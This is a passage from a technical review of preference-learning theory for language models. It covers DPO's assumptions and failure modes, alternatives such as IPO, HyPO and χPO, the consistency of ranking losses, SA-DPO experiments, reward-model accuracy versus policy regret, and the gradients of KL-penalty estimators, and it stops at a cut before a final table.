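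*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of mismatch with the triangle-curl. For three responses, Wills and colleagues add up the log-odds of 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1. Reward differences around a triangle always sum to zero, but here the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when some reward reproduces the preferences. They bound the excess loss of the best available model by two terms: one that depends on how well the model approximates reward functions and shrinks as the network grows, and one that depends on the triangle-curl and doesn't shrink.

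However, RLHF shares this failure. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that with an unrestricted policy, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided some finite reward fits them best. Both then learn from the same imperfect reward. If the target objective is RLHF with a learned reward, the fault is in that objective, so going back to two-stage training would not fix it.

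### Preferences without noise

When one response always beats another, the condition that a finite reward fits best is not met. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% win rate requires an infinite reward difference, which outweighs any KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β.

This can happen even if the true preferences are noisy. Suppose annotators prefer the first response in 80% of cases. Three independent annotators will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), giving an observed win rate of 100%. Many preference datasets contain only one verdict for each pair, so every observed win rate is 0% or 100%.

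Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO, which keeps the KL penalty but maximizes the probability that a response is preferred instead of a Bradley–Terry reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has an effect. In practice, IPO minimizes the squared difference between 1/(2β) and the gap in log-ratios between the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives the optimal probability of response 1 when the reference gives each of two responses 50%.

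| Observed win rate | β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 80% | 57% |
| 80% | 10 | 53% | 51% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% | 51% |

When the win rate is 80%, β still controls how far DPO moves from the reference, but at 100% it affects only how quickly training approaches DPO's optimum, not the optimum itself. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a small experiment with three responses, each pair compared once. DPO converged to always giving the response that won both its comparisons at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β grew.

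A reward model fitted to the same data would also have no finite optimum, so in principle RLHF has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its values finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Early stopping can replace some of it. Conflicting verdicts on similar prompts also partly average out, because a language model shares its parameters across prompts. To test whether the KL penalty still matters in a real training run, one can repeat the run with a much larger β. If the final policy hardly moves closer to the reference, the penalty has stopped constraining it.

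IPO doesn't remove DPO's other assumptions. In the numerical test where 50 of the 60 comparisons were between responses 1 and 3, IPO also reduced the expected reward, from 2 to 1.97. IPO also has a different target, and someone who believes that the Bradley–Terry rewards are real quantities, and that large differences between them matter, has a reason to prefer DPO's.

### Responses missing from the data

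The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the dataset. A paired-input test shows that this can be a problem even if the loss reaches its exact minimum. Suppose there are three responses, annotators compare only the first two, response 1 wins 73% of the time, and β = 1. The reference model gives the first two responses a probability of 49.95% each and the third 0.1%.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
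|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 73.0% | 0.73% |
| Response 2 | 26.9% | 0.27% |
| Response 3 | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| DPO loss | Minimum | Minimum |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.11 | 6.8 |

The two policies have the same loss because response 1 is 2.7 times as likely as response 2 in both. Policy B nearly always gives response 3, which nobody evaluated and the reference hardly ever produces. RLHF would penalize this, because it computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, and almost all of those would be response 3.

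*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this result. If the reference gives some responses zero probability, a policy can have nearly correct implicit rewards on everything the reference produces and still have an infinite KL divergence from it. DPO has a guarantee under global coverage, which means that no available policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. Its loss in J is then at most proportional to C times the square root of the reward error. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, RLHF needs such a limit only for policies near the reference, because the KL divergence of its policy from the reference can't exceed 2R/β.

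Global coverage conflicts with the assumption in line 3. A policy class that can represent every distribution includes policies that always give the reference's least likely response. With 10^470 possible responses, C would have to be at least 10^470, which would make the guarantee useless. A smaller class can have a smaller C, but it is more likely to exclude π*. Real networks may avoid the worst outcome by generalizing sensibly to new responses, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that.

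RLHF's guarantee also has limits. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference does, and that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if its reward model were unbounded. Gopalan and colleagues object that Song and colleagues' analysis does not establish whether minimizing the DPO loss would produce the bad policy. They also argue that global coverage isn't enough for DPO, since their own example satisfies it with C = 3. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues also assume that the implicit rewards are accurate on the reference's responses, and in Gopalan and colleagues' example they are not.

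Song and colleagues propose a remedy, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabeled responses sampled from the current policy. HyPO multiplies the gradient of each sample's log-probability by its log-ratio, which gives the correct KL gradient on average. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 under DPO to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%. DPO's large KL divergence is informative because the method is supposed to have KL regularization built in. Developers can measure this divergence after any DPO run by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging their log-ratios.

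### Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty

Even an exactly enforced KL penalty may be too weak. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to how slowly the KL divergence grows when a policy favours rare responses. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of 0.1% and the policy gives it 10%. The KL divergence is only 0.37, but the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses is 10.8, and this average determines how much data is needed to evaluate the policy reliably. The chi-squared divergence is based on the same average, so penalizing it discourages the policy from moving to responses that the data cover poorly.

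χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). This corresponds to a mixture of chi-squared and KL penalties. Suppose β = 0.1 and the learned reward of some response is too high by 1. Ignoring the normalizing constant, under the KL penalty this error multiplies the response's probability by e^10, about 22,000. Under the mixed penalty, the factor is about 9 for a response that would otherwise keep its reference probability.

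Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the reference policy covers that one policy, whereas guarantees for DPO generally depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class. The χPO result still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and they show that no method can have this guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

A more common remedy is to add a supervised term to the DPO loss that rewards high probability on reference responses. Huang and colleagues show that this doesn't secure the same guarantee unless the policy class is convex, a condition language models don't meet. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's own responses during training, which addresses the lack of coverage directly but requires more annotation.

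### When chosen responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 therefore give the same loss as 1.5 and −1.5, although in the first case the chosen response has become about seven times less likely. Rafailov and colleagues describe the gradient as raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, but according to Song and colleagues, several research groups had observed both probabilities falling during training.

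A small gradient step lowers the probability of the chosen response when the inner product of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probability gradients exceeds the squared length of the chosen response's gradient. In that case, the part of the step that lowers the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen response's probability, through their shared parameters, by more than the rest of the step raises it.

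Song and colleagues use a model with three responses to show where the lost probability can go. The responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. All three start at 33%. Suppose annotators compare only the second and third responses, and the second wins 73% of the time. With β = 1, gradient descent on the DPO loss converges to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The preferred response has become less likely, and most of the probability has gone to the first response, which no annotator saw. This happens because training raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second, and the first response has the most of the first feature and none of the second.

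If the true reward is also a weighted sum of these features, the first response is the best and DPO has generalized correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that falling probabilities can be desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre responses. But if the first response is bad for a reason the features don't capture, the same training promotes a bad response, and the loss is identical to the loss in the first case.

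In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the best response becomes less likely even at the exact minimum of the loss, so a better optimizer would not prevent it.

Developers can log the average log-probability of chosen responses separately from the margin between chosen and rejected ones. If that average falls, they need to read samples from the policy to find out which responses have gained probability. Penalizing the fall, as DPOP does, keeps the chosen responses likely but also limits useful generalization beyond the dataset. DPOP did better than DPO on MMLU-Pro, but it still reduced the expected reward in the numerical example with three responses.

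### The case for DPO

DPO is exact where its assumptions hold, and it is far simpler than the RLHF procedure it replaces. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, and Rafailov and colleagues' code for the loss takes only a few lines. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much less complex and more stable to train than RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the normalizing term in the implicit reward removes the need for a learned baseline, which PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF) uses to reduce noise in its gradients.

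The experiments in the 2023 DPO paper, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, favoured DPO over PPO. In writing positive film reviews, DPO achieved a higher reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In summarizing Reddit posts, DPO's output beat human-written summaries 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The advantage persisted on news articles, which neither model had trained on, where DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%. The film-review result shows that PPO was far from the optimum of its own objective, so a method with some bias can beat a more faithful one that is hard to optimize.

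Later comparisons that Song and colleagues review mostly favour methods that sample from the policy during training. In their own summarization experiments, HyPO improved on DPO, but its win rate was still lower than earlier win rates for PPO. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO lowered its score on MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, both methods raised the model's length-adjusted win rate, from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

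The choice also depends on what kind of feedback is available. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, says DPO's main disadvantage is that it can only use preference data. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO can use any reward, including an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. DPO remains a reasonable starting point for a developer who has only a fixed set of comparisons and lacks the resources to sample from the model during training.

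## Checking whether a lower loss means fewer errors

Developers watch the loss during training, but they want a model that misranks fewer response pairs and ultimately writes better responses. The fifth check is to find the inequality that links the loss to the ranking error, work out which models it covers, and then measure the ranking error and the model's behaviour directly.

Let u be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. In DPO, the score is the implicit reward, so u is β times the difference in log-ratios. The ranking error is the share of pairs with u ≤ 0, and the logistic surrogate is the average of log(1 + e^(−u)). For a single pair, this loss is 0.13 at u = 2, 0.69 at u = 0 and 2.13 at u = −2.

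### The guarantee for unrestricted models

Choosing the better of two responses is a yes-or-no classification, and the theory of surrogates for classification is well developed. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that every scoring function satisfies

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss.

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any function could reach, and ψ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error can't be larger than the excess loss. For the logistic loss, ψ(θ) = log 2 − H((1 + θ)/2), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is about θ²/2 for small θ, so an excess loss of 0.005 limits the excess error to 10 percentage points, and halving that limit requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

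The inequality is useful only if ψ is positive whenever θ is. Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex surrogate meets this condition exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. One of their counterexamples is e^(−2u) for u ≤ 0 and e^(−u) for u > 0, which is convex and always decreasing but has a kink at zero. If one response wins 60% of the time, the expected value of this loss is lowest at u = 0, where the two responses score equally, so even perfect training would leave them unranked. The logistic loss meets the condition because it is convex and has a negative slope at zero, with no kink there.

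### Ordering three or more responses

Ranking several responses by giving each a single score creates new conflicts. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) proved in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* that the usual convex losses on score differences are inconsistent in this setting, even when the preferences contain little noise.

The weights from one of their proofs show how this happens. Response 1 beats 2 in 25% of all comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 1%, 1 beats 3 in 50%, and 3 beats 1 in the remaining 24%. The order 1, 2, 3 contradicts 24% of the comparisons, the fewest of any order. Minimizing the logistic loss exactly gives responses 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.79, −2.47 and 0, which puts them in the order 1, 3, 2, although response 2 wins every comparison with response 3. Lowering the score of response 2 improves the fit to the 25% of comparisons it loses to response 1, and this outweighs the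 worse fit to the 1% it wins against response 3.

The mistake adds only one percentage point of error here, but with other weights that meet the low-noise condition it adds more than six. It occurs only when preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, because otherwise the logistic loss would recover the right order.

Duchi and colleagues prove that adding a margin, a required minimum gap between the two scores, doesn't restore consistency either. With a margin of 1 on every comparison in the example, response 2 still scores 2.9 below response 3. They propose a loss that is linear in the score differences, plus a penalty on large scores. Its optimum orders responses by net wins (wins minus losses), which are 0.51, −0.24 and −0.27 in the example, so the order is correct. This loss is consistent only if the order by net wins agrees with the majority on every pair. A convex loss that is consistent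 for arbitrary preferences is unlikely to exist, because finding the best order for them is NP-hard.

### Pairs that a model can barely separate

The classical theorem compares a model with the best of all possible functions, but training can only choose among the functions that a given network can represent. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) describes a stronger guarantee, which limits the excess error within a particular class of models by a function of the excess loss within that class. Whether such a guarantee exists depends on the loss. Zhong's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), derives guarantees for the logistic loss in classification, but shows that some well-known multi-class losses have no useful guarantee when built on the hinge loss. *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) gives negative results for pairwise ranking and, as a remedy, lets the model decline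 to rank some pairs.

Mohri and Zhong extend the negative results to preference learning. They consider classes of models in which, for any small number ε, there is some pair of responses whose scores no model in the class can separate by more than ε. They also assume that some model ranks each pair correctly and that the class contains the zero model, which gives every response the same score. Their proof needs only one pair, such as one where annotators always prefer the same response and the scores can differ by at most 0.01.

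| u | Logistic loss | Excess over the best available | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6882 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (zero model) | 0.6931 | 0.0050 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 0.6982 | 0.0100 | 1 |

The zero model's loss is within 0.005 of the best available, but its ranking error is 1. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller ε reduces its excess loss to about ε/2 and leaves the error unchanged, so no positive excess loss, however small, guarantees a ranking error below 1. The result holds even if ties don't count as errors, because a model with u = −0.001 has an excess loss of 0.0055 and ranks the pair in the wrong order.

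Under the classical theorem, an excess loss of 0.005 allowed at most 10 percentage points of excess error. The two results are compatible because excess loss is measured from a different baseline in each. An unrestricted function could bring the loss on this pair down to 0, so the zero model has an excess loss of 0.69 by the classical measure, and the theorem allows an error of 1.

### What the theorem does and doesn't rule out

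In their abstract, Mohri and Zhong write that minimizing the surrogate loss "to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high". Taken literally, this is false. The quantity log(1 + e^(−u)) / log 2 is at least 1 whenever u ≤ 0 and is never negative, so

ranking error ≤ logistic loss / 0.693.

Bartlett and colleagues prove that every surrogate meeting their condition has a bound of this kind after rescaling, and Mohri and Zhong use a version of it later in their paper. A loss of 0.07 means that at most 10% of pairs are in the wrong order, and a loss of zero means that none are. In the one-pair example, however, the loss can't fall below 0.688. The theorem is about the excess over the best achievable loss, and in this example only that excess can go to zero.

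The value of the loss in a training log therefore limits how high the ranking error can be, but a plateau doesn't show that the error is low. A loss that has settled at 0.6 may be very near the best this model can do, yet the bound guarantees only that the ranking error is below 87%. To guarantee that there are no errors on a set of n pairs, the average loss must be below 0.693/n, which is about 0.00001 for 60,000 pairs.

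Mohri and Zhong also prove that driving the DPO loss to zero can guarantee a ranking error of zero. This holds when the data consist of finitely many pairs with consistent, noise-free verdicts, and the model can rank them all correctly and scale up its logits (the raw numbers it converts into probabilities) without limit. They attribute both near-ties and unlimited scaling to modern language models, but in their framework no class of models can have both. If a class allows unlimited scaling and one of its models separates a pair correctly by 0.01, another separates it by 1,000. The negative result therefore applies to models with limited scores, for example because developers train only a small part of the network or stop training early.

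How much the near-ties matter depends on the data. The proof puts all the weight on one such pair. If near-ties make up 2% of a dataset, the same construction accounts for only 2 percentage points of error, and many of those errors would be harmless choices between two phrasings of one answer. But nearly identical responses can differ in a detail that matters, such as "5 mg" and "50 mg" in medical advice.

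### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong argue that a margin is necessary for consistency. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least γ, the excess error would be at most the excess loss divided by βγ. With β = γ = 1, an excess loss of 0.005 would allow at most half a percentage point of excess error. They acknowledge that neural networks can't satisfy this condition in general. A continuous model that prefers one response for some prompts and the other response for others must score the two equally for some prompts in between.

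They therefore put the margin into the loss, replacing u with u − γ. Writing φ(u) for the logistic loss, the new guarantee is

excess error ≤ (excess of the shifted loss) / φ(−γ) + gap.

The gap comes from requiring a margin that the model may be unable to reach. If scores can differ by at most K, and some model in the class ranks every pair correctly, the gap is at least φ(K − γ)/φ(−γ). For the pair that motivated the margin, with K = 0.01 and γ = 1, this is 1.306/1.313, or 0.994. The excess term for the zero model adds the remaining 0.006, so the guarantee allows an error of 1, as it did without the margin.

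On pairs that a model can separate, a larger margin reduces the weight of the excess loss but raises the gap. For K = 5, the lower limit on the gap is 1% with no margin, 1.4% with a margin of 1 and 14% with a margin of 5. Mohri and Zhong show that this limit is lower for losses that rise more steeply on wrongly ranked pairs. With K = 1 and a margin of 2, the limit is 62% for the logistic loss and 30% for the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³.

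In a test of this ordering on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, ranking accuracy reached 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. The difference may partly reflect training speed, because all three runs used the same learning rate and number of steps even though the losses differ in steepness. At a tie with a margin of 1, the slope is 12 for the cubic hinge and 0.73 for the logistic loss.

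### SA-DPO and its experiments

A uniform margin demands the same separation between two paraphrases as between a good answer and a bad one. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), which Mohri and Zhong propose instead, sets the margin for each pair in proportion to the semantic distance Δ between the responses:

−log σ(u − τΔ).

In the main experiments, Δ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, and τ is about 3.4, so a pair at distance 0.05 gets a margin of 0.17 and a pair at distance 0.5 gets a margin of 1.7.

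The audit from the second section shows that the SA-DPO training objective differs from the loss in the theorem. The guarantee for pair-dependent margins applies to a loss that divides each pair's term by φ(−τΔ), but the SA-DPO formula omits this division. For margins between 0 and 1.7, the missing weights vary by a factor of 2.7.

Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses a fixed margin and no reference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and split the test pairs into distinct and ambiguous ones at the median semantic distance.

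| Ranking accuracy | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct pairs | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

The gains on the hardest pairs are large compared with the variation between runs (at most 1.5 points). With Qwen2.5-7B and another dataset, SA-DPO again beat DPO by about two points and SimPO by about one. A judge model preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 prompts, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

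These gains are more convincing than Mohri and Zhong's explanation for them, which is that SA-DPO relaxes the margin on similar pairs. That is a fair description relative to SimPO, because they set τ so that both methods have the same average margin. But plain DPO is SA-DPO with τ = 0, so it has no margin to relax, and SA-DPO can only require more separation than DPO.

Their stress test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms has the same problem. DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and an average score difference of 1.70, while SA-DPO ended with a loss of 0.003 and a difference of 6.32. Mohri and Zhong describe DPO as stalled because it creates artificial differences between synonyms, yet SA-DPO separated the synonyms almost four times as far. DPO also probably ranked most of these pairs correctly, since a difference of 1.70 on every pair would give a loss of 0.168. The comparison with SimPO changes both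 the reference model and the margin. Running DPO with a fixed margin of 0.7 would separate these two effects. A run with shuffled distances would show whether semantic distance matters.

### How well trained models rank

Measured accuracy depends heavily on which quantities researchers compare. The reward accuracy that training libraries log compares the log-ratios of the model's probabilities to the reference model's. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) instead counts how often a model gives the preferred response the higher probability, because users receive samples from the model, not from the ratio. By this measure, well-known models trained with DPO or RLHF scored below 60% on most common preference datasets.

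On one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, four such models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly by raw probability and 53–54% by length-adjusted probability. The adjustment matters because preferred responses are often longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities. Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that perfect optimization would give. Under the KL-regularized objective, the ideal policy multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of annotators who prefer the first. For typical values of β, this accuracy was between 73% and 99%. These figures may be somewhat high because the calculation treats unanimous agreement among a few annotators as near certainty.

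The DPO loss can fall a long way without changing which response the model ranks higher. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the preferred one, and β = 0.1. Training that reduces this lead to 10 gives u = 4 and lowers the loss on the pair from 0.69 to 0.018. The pair then counts as correct when measuring reward accuracy, although the model still assigns the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one. The ranking reverses only when the loss falls below 0.0067.

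Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, and had mostly widened the gap on pairs that were already right. Some of this follows from the target objective, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The low ranking accuracy is a problem for someone who judges responses by the model's probabilities, but not for someone who uses the implicit reward.

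Neither ranking accuracy nor reward accuracy is enough to evaluate a model that writes responses. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and the win rate against other responses both rose at first. Later, the win rate declined even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on held-out pairs kept falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the reward gap too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

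### From an accurate reward to a good policy

The same mismatch appears when developers train a separate reward model. The reward model can have very few errors while the policy trained on it has high regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best available policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β = 0.1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
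| True reward | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learned reward | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Optimal policy for the learned reward | 5.7% | 2.1% | 92.2% |

The learned reward correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference. Yet optimizing it lowers the expected true reward from 0.05 to −0.92, while the optimal policy for the true reward would achieve 0.07.

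Training may stop long before it reaches that optimum. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy class, wrong rewards on sufficiently rare responses have a negligible effect on training up to a given time. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as that time grows, so the protection against such errors gradually disappears with longer training.

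Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee good results either, because accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, not the distances between them. If a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, the slope of its expected reward is a quarter of the difference between their rewards. A reward model that scores them 0.505 and 0.495 therefore trains the policy 100 times more slowly than one that scores them 1 and 0. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that as the variance of the rewards across the policy's own responses shrinks, training time grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3.

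Training on a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow where training on a very inaccurate one is fast. With 100 possible responses, a reward model that puts the best one first and reverses the order of all the others ranks only 2% of pairs correctly, but maximizing its reward still leads to the best response. Rescaling the rewards helps only if they are compressed evenly. It doesn't help when a reward model separates many responses well but not the ones the policy tends to write. Since those responses differ between policies, a reward model can suit one language model and not another. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found cases where training on a learned reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

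Some reward model errors help training. In a simple version of the setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, a response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre one has reward 0.5 and probability 30%, and the rest have reward 0. The average reward is 0.16, so the mediocre response's logit grows at 0.102 and the best one's at 0.0084. The policy moves towards the mediocre response and may stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response 0 would avoid this. The same reasoning is an argument against giving partial credit for half-correct answers when the model produces them much more often than correct ones.

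Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight ranking errors by the harm they do in training. The weighted accuracy usually predicted a model's performance after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have also tried to predict regret from the reward functions themselves, without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance designed for tasks with many steps, where adding a bonus for entering certain states and subtracting it on leaving them does not change which policy is best. EPIC first removes such bonuses, known as potential shaping, then computes the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. Shaping, shifting or rescaling a reward leaves the distance unchanged. The paper proves that the EPIC distance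 bounds the regret of optimal policies, and reports that the distance from a learned reward to the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments.

With a single prompt and a single step, there is nothing to remove, so the distance depends only on the correlation. For the three responses in the table above, weighted by the reference's probabilities, ρ is 0.43 and the distance is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. EPIC detects a problem that the accuracy of 99.6% does not show, because correlation takes the size of an error into account. But the result depends on which responses are sampled, and the distance is zero if the sample contains only the first two.

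*STARC* (2023) later showed a weakness in EPIC's regret guarantee. The paper defines a distance as sound if it limits regret as a fraction of the range between the best and worst possible returns, and proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound. EPIC's bound is instead proportional to the size of the reward function, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same total, for instance because most of the reward is shaping that cancels out. A regret bound of 0.1 is reassuring if returns range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.05, even the worst possible policy satisfies it.

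*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that removing the shaping requires evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses a related problem, which is that samples may cover only a few of the possible transitions between states.

Developers of language models can apply the same idea by correlating a reward model's scores with trusted human ratings, after subtracting each prompt's average from both. They need to repeat the comparison on responses sampled from the trained policy, because responses like the third one in the table rarely appear in samples from the reference policy.

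## Checking the gradient as well as the value: KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Gradient descent uses only the gradient of a loss, so a penalty can have the correct value at every step of training and still push the model the wrong way, or not push it at all. The sixth check compares the gradient the software computes with the exact gradient of the quantity in the target objective.

The best-studied case is the reverse-KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which is meant to keep the policy close to the reference. The K1 estimator, described in the first section, has the correct value on average, but its gradient averages to zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) argues that this error and some subtler ones may affect popular open-source libraries and the pseudocode of influential papers.

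### The two parts of the gradient

Let f(y) be an unbiased estimate, computed from one response y that the policy generates. Its average is Σ π(y) f(y), and both factors depend on the policy's parameters. By the product rule,

∇ Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ π(y) ∇f(y) + Σ π(y) f(y) ∇log π(y).

The first sum accounts for changes in the estimate for a given response, and the second accounts for changes in how often the policy generates that response. Automatic differentiation, which training software uses to compute gradients, treats the response as fixed and returns only the first sum.

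Developers can obtain the second sum by subtracting the estimate from the reward and treating it as a fixed number. Policy-gradient algorithms multiply each response's reward by ∇log π(y), so they multiply the estimate by it too. Shah and colleagues call this placing the estimate "in the reward", and they call differentiating it directly placing it "in the loss". The correct gradient is the sum of the gradients from the two placements, and either one alone can be wrong.

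### K1, K2 and K3

Three estimators are common, all from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

K1 = −log w, K2 = ½(log w)², K3 = w − 1 − log w.

K3 adds w − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero because Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1. K3 therefore has the same average as K1, but it is never negative and usually varies less between samples. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives these properties as the reasons to prefer K3, and they concern only its value. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's algorithm for training models to reason, samples several responses to each prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and puts K3 in the loss.

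When K1 is used in the loss, it contributes ∇log π(y) to the gradient. The average of this term over samples from π is Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y), which is the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so the average is zero.

K2 contributes −log w · ∇log π(y), the same term that appears in the second sum for K1. K1's first sum is zero, so its second sum is the whole reverse-KL gradient. K2 therefore has the right gradient even though its value is biased.

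K3 contributes (1 − w) · ∇log π(y). The 1 term averages to zero, as it does for K1, and the remaining term averages to −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y). This is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL.

To see the sizes, take the first section's two-response example, with policy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and reference probabilities of 0.5 each, and give the policy a single logit θ with π(response 1) = σ(θ). Raising θ slightly changes log π at a rate of 0.2 for response 1 and −0.8 for response 2. The reverse KL is 0.193 and its gradient is 0.8 × 0.2 × log 4 = 0.222. (The first section gave a slope of 1.39 because it differentiated with respect to the probability instead of the logit.)

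| | Response 1 (80%) | Response 2 (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1, value | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| K2, value | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| K3, value | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| K1, gradient in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| K2, gradient in the loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| K3, gradient in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

When the penalty is in the reward instead, K1 gives the correct gradient, 0.222. K3 gives 0.8 × 0.095 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.584 × 0.8 = −0.078, which has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. In general, K3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, which here is 0.222 − 0.300.

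Tang and Munos multiply the term w − 1 in K3 by a constant λ to show how little the value determines the gradient. The average value stays at 0.193 for every λ, but the gradient in the loss is λ times the forward-KL gradient. It would be 0.600 with λ = 2, zero with λ = 0, where the estimator is K1, and −0.300 with λ = −1. They conclude that K3 regularizes the policy only by accident, through a term meant to reduce noise.

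### Where forward and reverse KL lead

Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the reference, so K3 in the loss pulls the policy back toward the reference. Close to the reference, its gradient is about as large as the true penalty's. If the policy gives response 1 a probability of 0.52, the gradient is 0.01998 for the reverse KL and 0.02000 for the forward KL. At 0.99, the gradients are 0.045 and 0.49, so the forward KL's is almost eleven times as large.

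With a reward in the objective, the two penalties have different optimal policies. Under the forward KL, the optimal policy is β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is now the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The table shows the optimal probability of the better response in the first section's example, where the rewards are 1 and 0 and the reference gives each response 50%.

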